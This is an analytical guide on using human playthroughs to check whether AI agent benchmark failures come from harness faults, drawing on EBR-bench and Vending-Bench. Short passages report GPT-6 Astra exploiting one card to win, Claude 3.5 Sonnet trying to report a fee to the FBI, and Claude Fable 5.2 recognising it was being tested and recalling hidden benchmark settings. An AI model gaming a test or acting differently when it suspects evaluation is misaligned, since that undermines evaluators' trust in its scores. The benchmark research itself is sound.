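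| Attempts | Ten playthroughs, the last two scored | The same, with an option to finish early |
| Internet | Not available | Strongly discouraged |
| Incentive | An instruction to score as high as possible in the last two | $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses |

The pay scheme fits the task well. Sixty hours allow six hours for each playthrough, so beginners had time to read slowly. Players earned 25% extra if the better of their scored playthroughs reached ten objectives, and 50% extra if it reached 15. Epoch AI labelled the lower mark "better than AI", which gives an idea of how well the models were doing at the time.

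Players who wanted to finish early had to announce that their next two playthroughs would be the scored ones. This kept them from stopping after a lucky game and counting it. They could still start these playthroughs when they felt ready, which the agents could not, but that advantage seems small compared with the problem of keeping tired people playing a card game for 40 hours.

The two dropouts matter more. If they left because the game was going badly, the average of the remaining 13 is too high. The players were also people the benchmark's creators happened to know, so their average shouldn't be used to represent the general public.

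The highest human score so far is 21 out of 21. Epoch AI has since removed the detailed human results from the benchmark's page and refers readers to a social media thread for them. Its charts still show the average and top human scores as reference lines.

Improvement is harder to compare between people and models. For people, Epoch AI subtracted the better of the first two scores from the better of the last two. For models, it ran a separate test with only two playthroughs, told the model to score as high as possible right away, and compared the result with a full run. People who knew their early games didn't count might have played them carelessly and then appeared to learn more. Epoch AI read their game records and found no one doing this.

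#### Changing the agents' side to match

Testers usually adapt the person's conditions to the agent's. In this study, Epoch AI also moved the agents' conditions closer to the people's. On July 27 it changed the agents' main score from an average over the final playthroughs to the better of the last two, as in the human study. It stopped showing the agents the contents of the discard piles all the time and instead gave them a tool for looking inside, which was closer to what the people had. From then on, it also told the agents in the prompt that a human expert had reached 20 objectives.

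The prompt used for results after August 21, when the human study was already over, explained more clearly that the agents had to discover the 21 objectives for themselves. This brought it closer to the people's instructions, so agents tested earlier had a less clear account of the task than the people did. A newcomer's success with the clearer wording couldn't show that the old wording was sufficient. Epoch AI does not report how much the new sentence alone changed the scores.

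This kind of change improves a benchmark but makes an old failure harder to explain, because the people never tested the version in which the agent failed. The tester should keep a copy of the harness from the failed run and give the person that copy first.

#### The bug in the engine

Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, reviewed EBR-bench on July 31 under a contract with Epoch AI. It found no particular flaws in the game tasks, but it criticized the note-taking and compaction set-up and identified a bug in the game engine. Epoch AI fixed the bug on August 27, 12 days after the human study ended.

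The people and the agents used the same engine, so the bug was presumably present when the people played. Epoch AI doesn't describe the bug or say whether any player encountered or reported it, so the case doesn't show whether human players would have caught it without the audit.

Given the dates, if the perfect human score came from the study, as seems likely, the bug did not make any of the 21 objectives unreachable on that player's route. The bug may have appeared only with certain cards. A player may also have encountered it and mistaken it for a rule. A newcomer to a game with a thick rulebook has little chance of telling a strange rule from a bug, which is a good reason to include at least one player who knows the game well.

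#### What the models scored later

At launch, the models' scores stayed roughly flat over repeated play and far below the expert's 20. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than models from a year earlier because they started higher, not because they learned. A strategy guide added only a few objectives at that stage.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarizes this researcher's reports. The card let Astra bypass much of the game's difficulty, including managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and so shortens each day. The top human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card on September 22 because it wanted the benchmark to measure learning in general, not whether a model finds "one weird trick". Epoch AI reports that since Astra's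 release, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best.

The ban created a new mismatch, because the people played with the card available and the default test no longer allows it. Epoch AI found that losing the card made no significant difference to the scores of several other models, but unlike the best human player, none of those models had worked out how to exploit it. That player's 21 may therefore be too high a standard for a model playing without the card, and measuring by how much would require new human runs under the new rule.

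For the version with the card, Astra's perfect scores rule out a blocking fault in the interface more convincingly than the human study could. Astra achieved them through the agents' own prompts, tools and compaction, which the people on the private website never used in full.

Models have since begun to learn from practice too. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models were achieving two or three more. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

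### A one-page protocol

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines need more rigour and transparency before anyone can meaningfully compare people and models, and they provide a reporting checklist. A control needs less documentation than a full baseline study, but readers still need to know every way the person's conditions differed from the agent's.

Epoch AI discloses on its chess page that one player was accidentally shown a chess engine's solution to a puzzle. It excluded that puzzle, reported the player's result as nine out of 19 and explained the total in a note, so readers can decide whether the mistake matters.

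The protocol below is for the house game, and its entries are invented. The tester fills in the first part and all but the last row of the table before the session. A matched condition still gets a row, so readers can tell it apart from a condition the tester forgot.

- **Failed run:** run 14, score zero after 300 steps
- **Question:** can a player reach the cellar through this interface?
- **Harness:** the saved copy from run 14, with no later changes
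- **Entry point:** model call, with typed raw replies
- **Player:** an outsider who has played two text games and never seen this house
- **Success:** the official scorer records that the player is in the cellar
- **End of session:** success, 300 steps, four hours, or the player gives up

| Condition | Agent | Person | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Raw messages | Same characters in larger type | Person, slightly |
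| Images | None | None | No difference |
| Instructions | Full prompt | Full prompt, plus a sheet about login and pay | Neither, if the sheet has no hints |
| Reference material | None | None | No difference |
| Background knowledge | Has probably read about many text games | Has played two | Agent |
| Notes and memory | Last 50 steps and a summary | Same display, but remembers earlier steps | Person |
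| Step limit | 300 | 300 | No difference |
| Clock | Game waits; replies take seconds | Game waits; four hours in all | Agent, if the person runs out of time |
| Practice | None | 20 minutes in a different house | Person |
| Attempts at this task | 20 separate runs | One | Agent |
| Internet and AI assistants | None | Blocked | No difference |
| Pay and giving up | Cannot give up | $30 an hour, 25% bonus for success; may give up | Agent |
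| Help during the session | None | Step 41: tester confirmed that capital letters matter | Person |

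## Running the session and tracing a fault

Once the protocol is filled in, the tester can prepare the session, which should produce a log that someone else can compare line by line with the log of the failed run. A player's report that the game "felt broken" is much less useful, because nobody can check it against what the agent received.

### Freezing the version and choosing the tasks

The tester first saves everything that could change the result: the harness code, prompts, settings, task data, scorer and environment, including the versions of any installed programs. For the house game, all of this is in one folder. Saving everything may be impossible for an agent that works on live websites, in which case the tester should at least save the pages the agent received.

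Each run should also start from a clean state. Otherwise, if the agent's last run left the kitchen drawer open, the next player will start with it open. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the development records of 30 open-source agents and lists irreproducible environments and environments that leak state among the typical flaws.

Some failed runs can be explained without a human playthrough. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents adapt to changing business rules, checks possible causes in a fixed order, starting with the harness. If the sandbox timed out, the scorer crashed or the model's provider stalled for more than 90 seconds, the benchmark regrades the run and excludes it. A tester can usually find such cases in the log within minutes.

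It also helps to separate runs that broke off from runs that ended normally without solving the task. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a run as a valid completion if it ended normally and left the scorer something to grade, right or wrong. When a run ends abnormally, they look for timeouts, malformed commands and poor recovery from errors. When it ends normally but leaves nothing to grade, they look at how the agent stops and submits its work. Valid completions that scored zero are the best candidates for a human playthrough, since nothing in them obviously broke.

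From these, the tester can take any task on which many runs stopped at the same step, plus a few chosen at random, because choosing only suspicious tasks would make faults look more common than they are. One task that the agent usually completes is worth adding too. If the person can't complete that one either, the fault is most likely in the set-up built for the person.

### Logging the session and marking surprises

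The person's log should have the same fields as the agent's, with one extra field for the player's remarks. A step in the house game might look like this:

```
step:         38
request:      (every message the player could see)
reply:        ACTION: read notice
command:      read notice
status:       ok
raw_result:   (the game's full text)
observation:  (what the harness passed on)
state_change: none
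surprise:     "text stops in mid-sentence"
```

The status and the change of state need separate fields. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent sends a payment request to a simulated Venmo app. The request counts as a success but has no observable effect outside the agent. Someone who read only the status would think the money had moved.

Many agents' logs lack some of these fields. The tester can add them to the saved copy and repeat one agent run, so both logs are complete. The raw result is the most useful addition, because comparing it with the observation shows anything the harness lost.

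Whenever something surprises the player, they mark it and write down what they had expected. They should do this immediately, because an hour later they will have explained it away. They don't have to decide whether it is a bug. Their notes must go into the log without passing through the harness, which might otherwise treat them as part of the reply.

Afterwards the tester reads the log for problems the player missed. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 255 reported bugs in two coding agents and two agent-building frameworks. Each bug appeared only after a particular kind of reply from the model. In 108 cases the agent seemed to work normally but the result was wrong. The rest were 71 crashes, 34 visible error messages, 33 retry loops and nine hangs, most of which a person would notice.

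One of the silent bugs shows how easily a player can miss a fault. Codex had edited several files when compaction dropped the edits from its history, and it drew up a new plan as if it had just started. A person would have remembered the edits and carried on.

### Sorting the surprises

Most surprises fit one of five groups, and each group suggests which two parts of the record to compare first.

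| Surprise | In the house game | Compare |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A notice stops before it gives the code | Raw result and observation |
| Rejected valid command | "take brass key" gets "There is no brass here" | Reply and extracted command |
| Wrong state change | The player drops a lamp and loses the key too | Game state before and after |
| Misleading message | "The door opens", but it stays locked | Message and game state |
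| Wrong score | The player is in the cellar, but the task counts as unfinished | Final state and the scorer's rule |

A surprise can have more than one cause. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) lets a reviewer assign a primary cause and contributing ones, on the grounds that a plain failure label is too coarse. For instance, if the harness drops the word "key", the parser is the primary cause, but a vague error message may have contributed by keeping the player from finding a workaround.

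Some surprises are the player's mistakes or intended parts of the puzzle, and others stay unexplained. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends leaving a failure unresolved when the record doesn't show where it began, and naming the missing observation. A note such as "Unresolved, need the game's raw text at step 52" is more useful than a guess because the next person knows what to do.

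### Which failures a person is likely to notice

Two published classifications of agent failures help predict what a playthrough will catch. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) analysed 142 failed runs by three OpenAI models on airline, retail, file-system, customer-record and medical-record tasks. They labelled each run by the first part of the task that went wrong, so that later consequences didn't obscure the cause. In *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, Xu, Wen and Li (2026) sorted the failures of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, into four types, and people checked every label.

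Neither paper put people in the agent's place, so the last column here is a judgement about what they would notice.

| Failure | Classification | Would a person notice a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't gather all the information | Song and colleagues | Only if something shows that information is missing |
| Loses track of its location | Song and colleagues | Usually, when a file or room isn't where they expected |
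| Mishandles a tool's output | Song and colleagues | Probably not, though they may complain about its length |
| Breaks a rule of the task | Song and colleagues | Often not before the score arrives |
| Ignores a user's instruction | Song and colleagues | No, unless the instruction is unclear |
| Runs out of turns or tokens | Song and colleagues | Turns, yes; tokens, only if the screen counts them |
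| Writes a command that can't run | Xu and colleagues | Yes with typed raw replies; no with a form |
| Uses a working command wrongly | Xu and colleagues | Often not before the score arrives |
| Repeats itself without progress | Xu and colleagues | Yes, within a few tries |
| Reasons wrongly | Xu and colleagues | No |

Missing information is especially worrying because it is easy to overlook. In the medical tasks, the tool for fetching patient records returned only part of them by default, and the agent often didn't realize this. Ten of GPT-4.1's 11 failures on those tasks came from not finding everything it needed. A newcomer playing through the task could easily accept the partial record too, but a doctor might question why a 70-year-old's history covered only the past year.

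These labels describe where a run went wrong, but not whether the model or the harness caused the failure. For example, Song and colleagues found that models failed at simple comparisons and averages during a task but got them right when given only the relevant numbers. They attribute the failures to clutter in the model's input. A person who picked the right numbers out of the same clutter would report no fault.

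Xu and colleagues first look for commands that the environment couldn't execute, and only then for misuse or repetition. If an agent writes its command as ordinary text and keeps retrying without effect until it runs out of steps, they count this as a failure to issue a command, even though most of the log is repetition. The tester should likewise trace a surprise back to the earliest step that could have caused it.

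### Bugs in the person's own screen

If the tester builds a separate screen for people, some of the surprises will come from that screen. *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Taylor Gordon Lunt, describes a small experiment where this could have happened. Five friends and relatives, counted as a single player, competed against four OpenAI models and a player that moved at random in six board games, three of them invented for the experiment. The people used a web page, while the models received text with the rules, earlier positions and a list of legal moves.

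A reader who tried the page reported that after joining two fish into a shark, the fishes' old squares stayed selected, which made it unclear whose turn it was. The first time, the game also seemed to freeze, and the reader had to undo the move and repeat it. Lunt apologized, admitted to having "hacked the web interface together quickly", and mentioned a couple of other minor bugs to fix "at some point".

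The post doesn't show whether any of this affected the 90 recorded games. GPT-5 finished with 27 points and the people with 23.5, so four human losses caused by the screen would have been enough to reverse the ranking. The title ends in "(fixed)", but the post doesn't explain what that refers to or mention any correction to the results.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's fast answers on the screen also made one player rush, until Lunt told her to take her time. Lunt suggests giving every model the same fixed delay in future.

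In a control, the tester can check every surprise against the literal messages. If the odd behaviour appears only on the person's screen, it isn't evidence about the agent's interface. Display errors can also help the player, for example by showing a field that the agent never receives, and players seldom complain about those. The tester can catch such errors by automatically comparing the text on the screen with the outgoing request at every step.

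### Three follow-up tests

After sorting the surprises, the tester usually suspects a particular cause. Three short tests can narrow the search without another full session.

The tester replays the person's successful commands with a script that sends them one by one through the agent's parser and tools. This tests the software alone, because nobody is making decisions. The replay is most useful when the person worked through a form or terminal that bypassed the parser. The tester may have to translate the person's actions into the agent's commands, and the agent may be unable to take an action that has no equivalent. If the replay stops at a step where the person succeeded, the tester compares the two records of that step.

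A successful replay, like a reference solution, doesn't test whether a player could have found the commands from the observations. For the benchmark in *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), software agents that knew everything about the environment produced the model solutions, and the developers checked them by replay. People separately checked that each scenario was clear, feasible and solvable. Of 2,100 candidate scenarios, 1,500 passed the whole process.

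The tester reissues the agent's failed commands by hand. For each one, the tester restores the state in which the agent gave the command, then enters the agent's reply through the agent's interface exactly as logged, including any odd spacing. If a command such as "take brass key" fails again, the tester types it directly into the game. If the game accepts it, the harness is at fault. If the game also rejects it, either the command is invalid or the game is faulty, and someone who knows the rules has to decide which.

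Copying matters because people don't write the way models do. One of the bugs collected by Chen and colleagues crashed the agent framework LangChain when the model replied, "Assistant, how can I help you today?" The parser couldn't find a command in the reply and raised an error. A player trying to complete the task wouldn't type that, so an ordinary session would never have triggered the crash.

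**A person can take over where the agent got stuck.** The tester restores the game at, say, step 120 of the failed run and gives the person the messages the agent had at that point. If they reach the cellar, success was still possible from there, and the model's later decisions are the most likely cause of the failure. If they fail, but other people succeed from the beginning, something before step 120 caused the failure. The agent may have made a mistake it couldn't undo, or the harness may have damaged the game's state. Repeating the test from an earlier step with a new player narrows down when this happened.

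A takeover can also test the agent's memory. One player gets the agent's shortened history, and another gets the complete history from the log. If only the player with the complete history succeeds, the shortened one probably leaves out something important, though with only one player for each history, the difference may be due to skill.

### When randomness spoils a replay

All three tests depend on returning the environment to the same state, but many environments are partly random. If the game places the brass key in a random room, a replay of the winning commands may search the wrong drawer and fail even though nothing is broken.

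Small chances of a step turning out differently add up over a long run. If each of 40 steps has a 98% chance of turning out as before, the whole sequence repeats only about 45% of the time (0.98^40).

The usual way to reproduce a session's random events is to fix the seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random choices. *Environment Duels* (2026), which has language models create text games, requires games built from seeds and uses the same seeded game for both conditions in a comparison. But a seed reproduces the same events only if the program draws its random numbers in the same order, so one extra command early on can change everything that follows. A saved copy of the full state, including the random number generator, is safer for a takeover.

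Even then, clocks, network delays and live websites can differ from the original run. The replay script should therefore compare each observation with the original and stop at the first difference that matters. If the key is in a different place by step 12, the tester should record an invalid replay, because the later steps no longer test anything.

### An invented example: the cellar door

This example is made up. In this version of the house, the cellar door has a number lock, and the code is in the last sentence of a long notice in the hall. In 20 runs of up to 300 steps, the agent never opens the door.

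The tester freezes the harness and asks a newcomer to play by typing raw replies. At step 38 the player reads a notice that covers breakfast, boots and the neighbour's dog, then ends mid-sentence with "To open the cellar, enter". They note their surprise, guess codes and give up at step 126. Most of the agent runs had also got stuck after this notice.

According to the log, the game produced 640 characters and the observation contained 500. The harness cuts every observation at 500 characters without marking the cut.

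Next, the tester finds the code in the raw text and sends "ACTION: enter 4172" through the harness. The door opens, so the parser and the lock can handle at least that command. A second person takes over run 14 at step 90 and gets stuck too. When the tester shows them the missing sentence, they open the door on their next step.

The old logs show that the agent read the notice in 16 of the 20 runs. In the other four it never looked at the notice, so the sentence missing because of the cut-off can't be why those runs failed.

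The tester raises the limit to 5,000 characters, changes nothing else and runs the same model 20 more times. Seven of these runs open the door. If the repair had made no difference, the chance that all seven successes in the 40 runs would fall among the later 20 is about 1 in 240. A single new run would have been much weaker evidence, because agents' results vary so much from run to run. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, one pairing of model and harness solved 63% of a set of programming tasks in an average attempt, but 82% at least once in four attempts.

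It would be easy to stop here and report that the model opens the door 35% of the time. The 13 remaining failures have several causes, though:

| Runs | What happened | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agent never read the notice, though every description of the hall mentioned it | Probably the model |
| 4 | The agent typed "enter code 4172" and got "Wrong code" | A second harness fault |
| 3 | The agent read the code, and a later summary left it out | Unresolved |
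| 1 | The sandbox timed out | Exclude and repeat |

The instructions told players to "enter the code" without giving the exact wording, and the lock accepts only "enter 4172". Four agents that had the right number therefore received a message that it was wrong. This fault was there from the start, but no run could reveal it while the harness hid the code.

Song and colleagues saw the same effect in real tasks. After they improved the medical-record tools, GPT-4.1's failures to find information fell from ten to zero, but it ran out of turns or tokens on four tasks, up from none. The agents were now collecting more data, and some exceeded the token limit.

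The three unresolved runs need more care, since a fault that appears in failed runs isn't always what made them fail. Zhang and colleagues found that the model Kimi K2.7 averaged about 12 points out of 100 on a set of office tasks in one harness and 70 in another. In the weaker harness, 40.5% of attempts contained a point where the model planned an action and then sent nothing, which never happened in the stronger one. Most of the gap must have another cause, though, because within the weaker harness those attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others.

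The tester can make the same comparison in the house game by checking whether any of the seven successful runs also lost the code in a summary. If some did, and the agent went back to the hall and read the notice again, the lost code doesn't fully explain why the other three runs failed.

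## What the person's success or failure shows

In the cellar example, the tester could settle most of the argument from the log because it recorded exactly where the harness dropped a sentence. In many other sessions, no log entry looks wrong, and someone has to interpret the agent's score of zero knowing only whether the player reached the goal.

### What follows from a success

Suppose a newcomer using the agent's interface reaches the cellar at step 90 and the scorer records a win. This shows that, on that route, the messages contained enough information for this player, the commands they typed worked, and the scorer can recognize success. It also shows that the task is possible through this interface, which is often the point in dispute.

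A player's success shows only that the route they took can be completed. If they climbed in through the garden hatch, their win is no evidence about the number lock on the cellar door, where the agent's runs ended. The tester should check whether the player passed through the step where the agent got stuck. If they didn't, letting a person take over from that step is more useful than another full playthrough.

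A person's success makes a blocking fault less likely, and the tester can estimate by how much, but it doesn't prove that the model failed because it is weak. The person may have remembered something that the harness had removed from the agent's history, or guessed a lock's code because 1234 is a common choice. There may still be a fault on other routes through the task, in only some runs, or in a part of the software that the person's run didn't use.

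### Why people fail

A failure has at least five possible causes, and the tester needs different evidence for each.

| Cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Harness fault | The log shows lost information or a rejected valid command |
| Unreadable format | The fact was in the messages, and the player finds it once someone lays them out better |
| Lack of skill | An expert succeeds through the same interface |
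| Fatigue | Mistakes cluster late in the session, and a fresh player carries on without trouble |
| Hard task | Experts fail with their ordinary tools too |

These causes can combine. A tired player is more likely to miss the one useful line in a page of JSON, which an expert would have known to look for.

### Putting numbers on the result

As an illustration, suppose the tester thinks before the session that there is a 40% chance of a blocking fault. A person succeeds 80% of the time if there is no such fault, and 10% of the time if there is one, by finding a way around it or by knowing something the agent didn't.

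Out of 100 set-ups like this one, the tester would expect:

| | Person succeeds | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking fault | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| No blocking fault | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

People succeed in 52 of the set-ups, and four of those have a blocking fault. A success therefore lowers the chance of a blocking fault from 40% to about 8% (4/52), while a failure raises it to 75% (36/48).

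The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that people succeed 80% of the time when nothing is broken. Suppose the interface is awkward, with observations in long lines of coordinates, and that rate is only 30%. Then 42 of the 60 sound set-ups also produce failures, and a failure after a long session raises the chance of a fault by only six percentage points, to about 46% (36/78). A success is still informative, since it lowers the chance to about 18% (4/22).

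The tester can get the same answers more quickly by dividing the chance of the result with a fault by its chance without one, then multiplying the prior odds of a fault, here 40 to 60, by that ratio. A failure is 4.5 times as likely with a fault as without one when the interface is easy to use (0.9/0.2), but only about 1.3 times as likely when it is awkward (0.9/0.7).

Before paying anyone to attempt the disputed task, the tester should estimate how often a competent person would succeed if everything worked. Having people try a different task in the same harness, one the agent usually completes, gives a rough estimate. If most of them fail, a person's failure on the disputed task is only weak evidence that the task or harness is broken.

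Testing more players helps. With the 80% figure, two failures raise the chance of a fault to about 93%, and a failure followed by a success leaves it at about 27%. With the 30% figure, two failures raise it to only 52%. These calculations overstate the benefit because they treat the players' results as independent. If two newcomers fail because they lack the same skill, the second failure adds almost no evidence of a fault.

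The starting figure matters as well:

| Chance of a blocking fault beforehand | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 33% |
| 40% | 8% | 75% |
| 60% | 16% | 87% |

These rows use the 10% and 80% success rates. The last row might suit a task that a frontier model has tried many times and never completed, and the first might suit a harness in which the same model regularly completes similar tasks. Testers who start in different rows can reasonably disagree after watching the same session, so a report should state the starting figure and the reason for it.

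### Faults that appear only sometimes

A blocking fault affects nearly every run, so one playthrough will probably reveal it. An intermittent fault may take many playthroughs to find. If it appears independently in 10% of runs, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is 0.9^*n*. Ten runs therefore have a 65% chance of revealing it, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95%.

| Share of runs with the fault | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
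|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 40% | 6 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

The 95% is the chance that a fault of this kind, if present, would have appeared by then, not the chance that there is no fault. If the tester initially put the chance of a fault that affects one run in ten at 40%, one clean run lowers it to 37.5%, and 29 clean runs lower it to about 3%.

Hiring 29 people to enter a cellar is impractical and often unnecessary. A fault that appears in 10% of runs can lower the agent's success rate by at most ten percentage points, so it can't explain why an agent scored zero in all 20 of its runs. Such a fault matters when the disputed difference is small, such as 63% for one model and 68% for another. In that case, a script can repeat one person's successful commands 29 times overnight to check for the fault.

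Repeated runs of a script can still miss a fault, because treating the runs as independent assumes that every run has the same chance of meeting it. If the harness fails only when the player carries more than ten objects, a script that takes the brass key and goes straight to the cellar could run 1,000 times without triggering the failure. When a fault depends on what the player does, varying the route is more likely to reveal it than repeating the same one.

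### One person and a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) contains the best-documented case of a person taking a model's place, and it shows how little a single run can settle. The paper, by the founders of the agent-testing company Andon Labs, tested whether models could keep a simple business going for a long time. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, sets prices and collects the takings. A second agent does the physical work, such as moving cans from the storeroom to the machine.

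Another model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about them. To simulate customers, GPT-4o also sets a reference price for each product, a usual level of sales and a measure of how far sales fall when the price rises. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The final score is net worth, which includes cash, money still in the machine, and unsold goods at their wholesale price.

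For comparison, one person did the task for five hours through a chat interface, where they "acted as the LLM, writing text and selecting tools". They knew nothing about the simulation beforehand and had to learn it from the agent's instructions and what happened. They haggled over prices, bought many kinds of product to see what sold, and looked up past sales statistics. They kept email addresses and account numbers in the agent's scratchpad.

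The person finished with $844.05 after selling 344 items in 67 simulated days. The models in the table are long out of date, but they are the ones tested on the same version of the task.

| Player | Runs | Average net worth | Worst run | Average items sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| Person | 1 | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
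| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 |

#### What the run establishes

When a score is in dollars, the tester should decide before the session what counts as success, and for a control, making a profit is the sensible standard. The person succeeded by that standard, while an owner who did nothing for 67 days would have had $366 left. Measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average, though, the person failed badly.

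By that standard, the run shows that a newcomer could understand the instructions, that orders led to deliveries and deliveries to sales, and that the scorer could record a gain. It is less clear how much of the agent's software the person used. They selected tools, so they probably couldn't have made the mistake that ruined o3-mini's worst run, where the model spent about 1,300 messages writing about using a tool instead of calling it.

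The human run added little evidence about whether a fault blocked success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold an average of 1,560 items through the agent's real interface, which is stronger evidence that the business could work.

The models' runs often collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. In the shortest, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

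Backlund and Petersson traced most such collapses to one misunderstanding. The agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date given in the supplier's email, but sometimes they came later that day. The agent then told its helper to stock the machine, received an error, and tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. Backlund and Petersson write that a person could fully recover, for instance by waiting for the email that confirms delivery.

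That is a reasonable judgement, but their account of the human run doesn't mention the participant being misled by an early date and recovering. Even if that had happened, the email could still have lowered the models' scores. A message that leads most models to the same wrong belief might need clearer wording. Rerunning the models with a delivery time in the email would show how much better they do with that change, which a person's profit can't show.

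#### How far one run can go

If a fault in the simulation had ruined two runs in five at random, about the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to make a profit, a person playing once would still have had a 60% chance of a clean run. It would have taken six runs, or about 30 hours of play, to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

The person's run also ended too early to show that the later part of the simulation works correctly. It ended on day 67, when the person was still selling, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102 on average and o3-mini's on day 86.

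Stopping early also complicates the comparison of scores. The person gained $344 in 67 days, or about $5 a day. Dividing the paper's averages suggests that o3-mini's runs lasted roughly 107 days, for a gain of under $4 a day. The person may well have run the shop better, despite the lower final score.

The person's result looks best against the models' worst runs, but Backlund and Petersson point out that this comparison is lopsided because each model had five chances to do badly and the person had only one. If the person had been exactly as good and as erratic as a given model, their one run would still have had a five in six chance of beating the worst of the model's five.

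*Vending-Bench* predicts that people's results would vary much less than models' results do, based on the participant's own estimate that they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played. The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts* calls the person's performance "steady" but notes that it was a single run. The description fits that run, since sales never stopped. It is unknown whether a second person, or the same person on another day, would have ended near $844.

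### The $63,000 nobody earned

A later version of the benchmark, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, has a very different human figure. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 over the simulated year. The agent runs the machine for the full year and is scored only on its final bank balance. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs also gave agents better tools for notes and reminders.

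Andon Labs calculated that amount; no person earned it. The calculation assumes that a good player would stock the most profitable item the models had found, negotiate suppliers down to half price and find the best configuration. The company regards the first two assumptions as conservative.

If the participant in the first study had kept gaining $5 a day for a year, they would have ended with about $2,400, less than 4% of $63,000. The two versions differ too much for an exact comparison, but most of this gap comes from comparing a beginner's result after an afternoon with a target for an expert who has already worked out how the simulation behaves, though a chart could label either one "human".

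Models have improved greatly on the new version. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs gives results for the three models in the title. Andon Labs averages five or six runs for each model. A Chinese report of November 15, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026), adds Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored highest of the five, and Claude Fable 5.2, which was twelfth on the full list.

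| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

The top score is about 26% of the $63,000 estimate. Epoch AI concludes from this that even the best models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled human could. That may be right, but the estimate can't serve as a control because nobody produced it by playing through the interface. If the simulated suppliers never agree to half price, for example, the simulation itself accounts for part of the gap. The models made profits, so no fault makes profit impossible, but we don't know whether anyone could reach $63,000.

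Paying a skilled person to play a full simulated year would cost about as much as one model run. At the first participant's pace, the year would take about 27 hours, which comes to a little over $800 at the $30 an hour Epoch AI paid its board-game players. One run of GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees, according to Andon Labs.

Even a perfect human run wouldn't fully explain a model's low score, as Claude Fable 5.2's result illustrates. 新智元, citing a post by Andon Labs, reports that the model identified the run as a test and recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper, including each product's hidden price settings. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it treated the event as a possible trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs considers the model's reluctance to take risks only part of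 the reason for the low score. A person who had never read the paper wouldn't have these suspicions, so their success couldn't reveal this cause.

### People who fail when nothing is broken

The calculation with the awkward interface assumed that people may fail 70% of the time even when everything works. Two experiments, one with a game and one with plain text, make a failure rate that high plausible.

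Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a small browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked different but kept the same layout, reward and shortest route to the door. In one, plain coloured blocks replaced the key, the door and the dangers. In another, coloured blocks covered every space on the platforms, so players couldn't see which ones mattered. A separate group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

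| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects removed | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. In the version with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the hardest version in the table, many people quit, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep the others playing. Many players said they could finish only by memorizing the game.

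Every version was winnable and the arrow keys always worked, but a tester with a strict time limit would have recorded mostly failures. Players had at most 30 minutes, so an average of 20 minutes means that at least 60% of the players counted in it needed more than five minutes. Five minutes is nearly three times the average for the original game.

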